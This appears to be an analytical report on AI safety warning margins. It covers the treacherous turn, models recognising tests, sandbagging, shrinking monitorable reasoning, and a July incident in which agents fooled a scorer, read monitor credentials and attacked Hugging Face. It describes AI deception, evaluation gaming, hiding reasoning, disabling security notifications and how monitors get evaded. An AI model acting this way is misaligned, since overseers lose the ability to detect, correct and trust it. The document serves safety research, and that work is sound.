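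Prediction error becomes a less useful warning as models improve. Text is partly unpredictable, so the error has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach this floor, while each small gain brings a larger jump in ability. Prediction error would then be least informative when the danger was greatest, as the level gauge at Texas City was.

### Gradual or sudden?

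For warning margins, the question is how much a dangerous ability can grow between one tested model and the next. This is narrower than the long-running debate over whether AI will improve gradually or in a leap, which is usually about the whole economy.

Paul Christiano set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that because many people are trying to build useful AI, before anyone has a system that does something extremely well, somebody will have one that does it slightly worse, and people will already be using it. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, a weaker version of a dangerous ability should come into public use first, where everybody can examine it.

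AI Impacts, a research project, searched the history of other technologies for leaps and found ten events that put some measure of progress more than a hundred years ahead of its earlier trend. One was the steamship Great Eastern, which was vastly larger than any ship before it. Large jumps are therefore possible but uncommon. AI Impacts was looking for such jumps, so its sample overrepresents them.

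Yudkowsky's case for a leap compares AI research to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. Each layer slightly raised the number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, and the reactor became critical when that number reached one. Yudkowsky argued that AI research could reach a similar threshold when AI systems improve themselves so well that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. A smooth rise in the inputs would then produce a sudden change in the result.

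In 2022 Nate Soares argued that a different kind of leap might occur, in which a system's abilities extend to many new fields at once but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. Precursors and safeguards would then both lag behind the system's abilities. Anthropic lists a milder form of this among the limitations of its August report, where it writes that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

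So far, cyber security seems to fit Christiano's view. OpenAI passed a named intermediate level seven months before the next one, and people were using weaker versions throughout. The steadiness of Epoch's index also fits his view, but it is very weak evidence for it because, as the 40 tests show, the index would look the same if dangerous abilities arrived in leaps.

Mathematics looks more like a leap. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when one model, at 0.76, began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries could come in pre-training research as early as 2027, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. The steep fall in perplexity during 2026 is weaker evidence for this, since OpenAI attributes most of the fall to years of research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Nothing yet shows a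 self-sustaining reaction. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace, is probably the closest anyone has to a measure of how near one is.

The Chicago reactor supports caution more than fatalism, though. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the stack grew and worked out in advance roughly which layer would start the reaction. They also had control rods to stop it. They had notice because they knew the critical value was one, and because no single layer could carry them far past it.

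AI developers don't know the level at which a dangerous capability will appear, but they can limit how much capability they add at a time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes successive capability thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests, which developers would not pass until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. For the first threshold, the criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Such a limit can work without anyone predicting which ability will appear next, provided that developers stop often enough to check for new ones.

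Perplexity is not enough on its own, because the blind spot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have allowed nearly three years of progress without a stop. Companies would also have to agree on a common text to measure it on, as each now uses its own. And a limit that only one company keeps slows only that company. OpenAI says that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

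## Does the margin survive if the system can hide its approach to the limit?

The level gauge at Texas City gave operators false readings because somebody had set it for the wrong liquid. The tower could not detect that it was being monitored, but an AI system may be able to. Developers judge a model largely by its output, such as its answers to tests and the reasoning it writes while working on them. A model that can identify who is testing it, and what they will do with the result, may behave differently for them than for anyone else. Its test results can then stay the same, or even improve, while the danger grows.

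### The treacherous turn

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the extreme case, which he called the treacherous turn. In this scenario, a system has an aim its developers would reject, and it understands its own situation. While it is weak, pursuing the aim openly would lead them to retrain it or shut it down, so its best strategy is to behave well. That behaviour earns it trust and wider use. The developers notice that smarter versions cause fewer accidents and conclude that intelligence makes these systems safer. Eventually the system becomes too strong for anyone to stop. It no longer gains anything by cooperating, so it acts on its aim, just when its safety record is at its best.

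Whether a system does better by waiting depends on its chances of success now and later, and on its chance of still being in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt today would succeed 2 per cent of the time and an attempt in two years 80 per cent. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of still being in use by then, waiting gives it an 8 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If its developers replace models so often that it has only a 1 per cent chance of still being in use, waiting gives it a 0.8 per cent chance, so it does better by trying now. Frequent replacement might therefore provoke early attempts, most of which would fail. The exception, which Bostrom also raised, is a system that expects its successor to have similar aims and so loses little by being replaced.

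The argument needs several premises. The system must have a lasting aim that conflicts with what its developers want and extends beyond its current task. It must know that people are observing it and how they would react. It must be able to keep behaving well in every test and every copy, and its power must grow while it waits. Finally, the developers must be relying on its behaviour to judge its aims, because a tool that could detect the aim directly would have revealed it all along.

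Bostrom also described a version without deceit. A system built to make people happy might do so by being helpful until it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Its earlier good behaviour would be sincere, so a search for signs of lying would find nothing.

Passing safety tests is evidence that a model is harmless, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a harmful model would be to fail them. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a harmful aim, and it then passes every test, as a harmless model certainly would. If a harmful model would have a 20 per cent chance of passing them all, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If a harmful model would have a 95 per cent chance, the estimate falls only to 9.5 per cent. Nobody knows which pass rate is closer to the truth for current tests. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar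 point about honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could apparently do harm unnoticed. They argue that misbehaviour in a honeypot shows that a model is misaligned, but good behaviour is not robust evidence that it is aligned.

### Would a weaker system give itself away?

One reply to Bostrom is that a system will probably try to deceive people before it is any good at it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this the "sordid stumble" in 2015. Someone is more likely to catch an attempt if many copies of a model try. If 50 copies try independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is about 0.5 per cent.

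The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a failed deception of this kind. It left a huge amount of evidence, most of which people read only afterwards. Such a failure gives a usable warning if somebody is looking at the time, but it may do so only once. A developer who catches a model lying will normally train it not to, and the model may learn either to stop lying or to lie more carefully. Either way, the developer stops seeing lies, so they learn most by finding the cause before training the behaviour away.

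Others reply that skill at deception grows gradually, so developers can track it. OpenAI measures one part of this skill by testing how often a model follows instructions about its written reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, while answering a question. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports success rates of 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long.

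An alarm set at 10 per cent would have gone off at Sol, one model before the big rise, while an alarm at 20 per cent would not have gone off until Astra. The quantity is graded, but it rises in steps so large that a developer gets at most one model's notice. Nobody knows what value would be dangerous, and the test works only if the model tries, so a model with a reason to hide the skill could deliberately fail.

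Deception also involves several skills, which don't necessarily improve together. In one test, OpenAI told both models to leak confidential figures without being noticed. Astra hid the figures more clumsily than Sol, and a monitor that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often.

A third reply is that some systems will conceal less well than others, so one of them will expose the problem. They do differ. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an Indian study in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. Some prompts hinted that people might monitor the answers, and others that nobody would. The models followed the rule more often when the prompt hinted at monitoring, by an average of about 5 percentage points for one model and about 50 for another. A tester who compared the two conditions would spot the second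 model at once but might miss the first.

But a clumsy model's mistakes mainly warn its developer about that model. Other companies get only a hint, which is stronger if they train their models in a similar way, and they have to act on it while their own tests look fine. A well-behaved system also may not report others that misbehave. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent in the July incident that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, but the quoted reasoning doesn't mention telling anyone.

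### Models that recognise a test

One of Bostrom's premises, that the system knows when people are observing it, has become much easier to satisfy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read Astra's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic looks for these signs in both its models' words and their activations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores how much recognizing the test affected a concrete choice.

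| What the testers counted | Earlier models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo: runs in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| OpenAI: the same, in simulated coding work for its staff | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Anthropic: audits in which test recognition shaped a choice | Opus 5: 32%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36% | Mythos 5.2: 43% |

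Apollo's figure was 50.6 per cent at Astra's highest effort setting. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated. OpenAI expects the problem to grow because an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

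Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The clearest sign of such a change comes from peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short study by a pseudonymous researcher who calls the results very tentative. The researcher gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57 per cent of the time without the line and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2, the next version, took it 34 per cent of the time without the line and 7 per cent with it. The gap grew from 4 points to 27 in a single release, four days after the same researcher had published a post on how models often kept cheating even when it was obvious that they were in a test.

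Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, that compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones, but they did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 points. This seems to be because many guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Runs succeeded 61 per cent of the time when the model worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, and 23 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones. For a warning margin, an error in this direction is less dangerous because it produces false alarms, but the test results still differ from real behaviour.

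A worse possibility is that a model mistakes reality for a test. In some runs of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber security challenges, Astra attacked targets outside its task. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced it. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes is simulated, the result is little evidence of how it would act in the real world. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of the real environment as simulated before they overstepped.

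These doubts apply to the good results as well. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never went for the planted target, while Sol did most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this is weak evidence, because in at least half the runs Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it. Apollo also concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured gave no substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

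OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models and found 34 serious flags for Astra against 73 for Sol. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is only a partial answer, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, and OpenAI warns elsewhere that reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in the written text.

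Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, can hide that a model has passed a capability threshold. If a developer plans to add safeguards when a model solves half of a set of dangerous tasks, a model able to solve 60 per cent could choose to solve 30 and not trigger them. METR published *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts for testing monitors, with a warning that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. Barnett and Thiergart discuss fine-tuning the model on correct answers until it shows what it can do. This works where people know the answers, as with published software flaws, but fails for abilities beyond those of any human.

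### Can people still read the reasoning?

For a few years developers have had an unusually good indicator of approaching harm, because models reason in ordinary language before they act. This text doesn't faithfully record everything that happens inside the model, and METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating it more as a scratchpad than as a narrative. A model working through a long plan needs somewhere to keep its intermediate steps, so if it attempts difficult misbehavior, some of those steps should appear in the text.

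METR found that at least a fifth of the July agents it studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and that they were often very explicit about wanting to mislead the automatic scorer. They showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR is unsure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on written reasoning may have left the agents unconcerned about who reads it. This openness is the best evidence against the idea that models already hide their intentions, but investigators tend to find the deception that is easiest to detect, and METR could not rule out subtler tampering.

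Two months later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol" and that it is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the loss comes from shorter reasoning that leaves out what a monitor needs. When Astra reasons at length, the gap mostly closes.

The scratchpad argument still holds for Astra, but it applies to fewer tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model can conceal reasoning it depends on inside unrelated text, so hiding should be possible mainly on tasks that need no written reasoning. The range of such tasks has grown a lot. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have risen about tenfold.

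OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor* says there is a "very high" chance that within a year this monitoring will no longer serve its current purpose. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some of the model's better behaviour may be a warning sign. If Bostrom is right, we should expect this disagreement, because a model that has improved and a model that has learned to look improved would give the same results.

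Part of the worry is about future models rather than Astra itself. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more of its work without writing it down. They feared that competitors would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, which rose during reinforcement learning for reasons the company is still investigating.

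OpenAI has also said that it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. With such a limit, developers could get warning that monitoring itself is failing, provided that monitorability declines gradually and they test it regularly and stop when it gets too low. The test has to catch the decline before a model learns to do well on it for the wrong reasons.

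### Was July the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators METR and Redwood Research sent to OpenAI, published her personal view of the incident in late August. She found hundreds of agents cooperating on long projects to fool the scorer, some of them risking failure on their own tasks to help the group. She had expected only a few agents, each breaking out separately to look for answer keys. She wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

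She specifically forecast that agents would probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company. The danger would then build in stages as the hidden agents weakened the systems meant to find them and drew in newer models, while the company handed over more of its work to AI. She called July a major warning shot but doubted that another as clear would come in time, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what they found. In her view, the July agents had made little effort to be stealthy, but could easily have been stealthy if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

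In the other published summary of the same investigation, METR and Redwood instead emphasized that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical example of the most severe cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description. Readers of Cotra's post also objected. One went through the ways AI might seize power and thought most of them would be out of reach within six months. Another suggested that agents trying very hard to finish a task would find secrecy and cooperation useful even without a separate wish to rebel.

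The last objection changes the explanation for the concealment more than the danger, because a system that hides something to improve its test score is still hiding it. The objection does matter for the treacherous turn, which requires a goal that outlasts the task, and the July transcripts don't clearly show one. The "half of the way" figure is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much more scale, cooperation or stealth a takeover would take. Cotra's doubt about future warnings has stronger support, since the loss of readable reasoning in Astra, which came within days of her writing, is evidence for it.

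### A second sensor

When engineers cannot trust one gauge in a plant, they add another that works on a different principle and shares no parts with the first. For AI systems, the candidates for a second gauge are measurements of the model's internals and of its effects in the outside world, both of which are harder for a model to control than its own words.

Anthropic measures test recognition from the model's internals, which is a real improvement because it can detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Readers of the 43 per cent figure therefore can't tell whether to trust the safety results slightly less or hardly at all. Probes on a model's activations also need examples of the bad state they are meant to detect, and nobody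 has a confirmed example of a model waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

Another check is to compare a model with itself. The one-line experiment on Fable 5.2 measures how much the model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested, without requiring researchers to know what it is thinking. But a model that could recognise the test without the extra line would behave well in both versions, so the gap would be zero, as it would be for an honest model. Because flaws that nobody planted are harder for a model to recognise as a test, the researcher also tried an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and Fable 5.2 exploited them.

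In July, outside effects gave better warning than any reading of intentions, because an agent can misstate its purposes but has to send traffic to a server to attack it. The alerts before the break-in came from unusual network traffic and a crashed service. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

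But many outside effects are themselves the harm, or come just before it. They can still warn of the next, larger harm, as the first stolen file can warn of the thousandth. Cotra's hidden deployment would have an earlier effect, because it would use computing power. A company could compare the processors it is running with the jobs it knows about, much as the Texas City operators could have compared the flow into the tower with the flow out. If the records of 100,000 processors are accurate only to 1 per cent, a hidden deployment on 2,000 of them would stand out, but one on 500 would not.

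A second monitor helps only to the extent that its misses are independent of the first's. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous approach in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. If half of each monitor's misses come from a cause that blinds both, such as an agent gaining control of the machine they run on, both will miss about one in 19. In that case, the second monitor cuts misses by about half instead of nine-tenths.

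Shared causes are a practical problem, as the July agents showed when they read the monitoring tool's credentials. Infobae reports a milder case at OpenAI, in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off, though it had no plan to hide anything. A meter that agents cannot write to, on hardware they have no password for, would have kept working in both cases.

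Training can also make a separate instrument lose its independence. If a developer trains a model until a probe stops firing, the model may have lost the harmful tendency or only the pattern that the probe detects, and the probe cannot show which. Developers therefore need to keep some instruments out of training. OpenAI did this in its jailbreak tests, where half of the attacks on Astra came from an attacker model that had supplied none of the training data.
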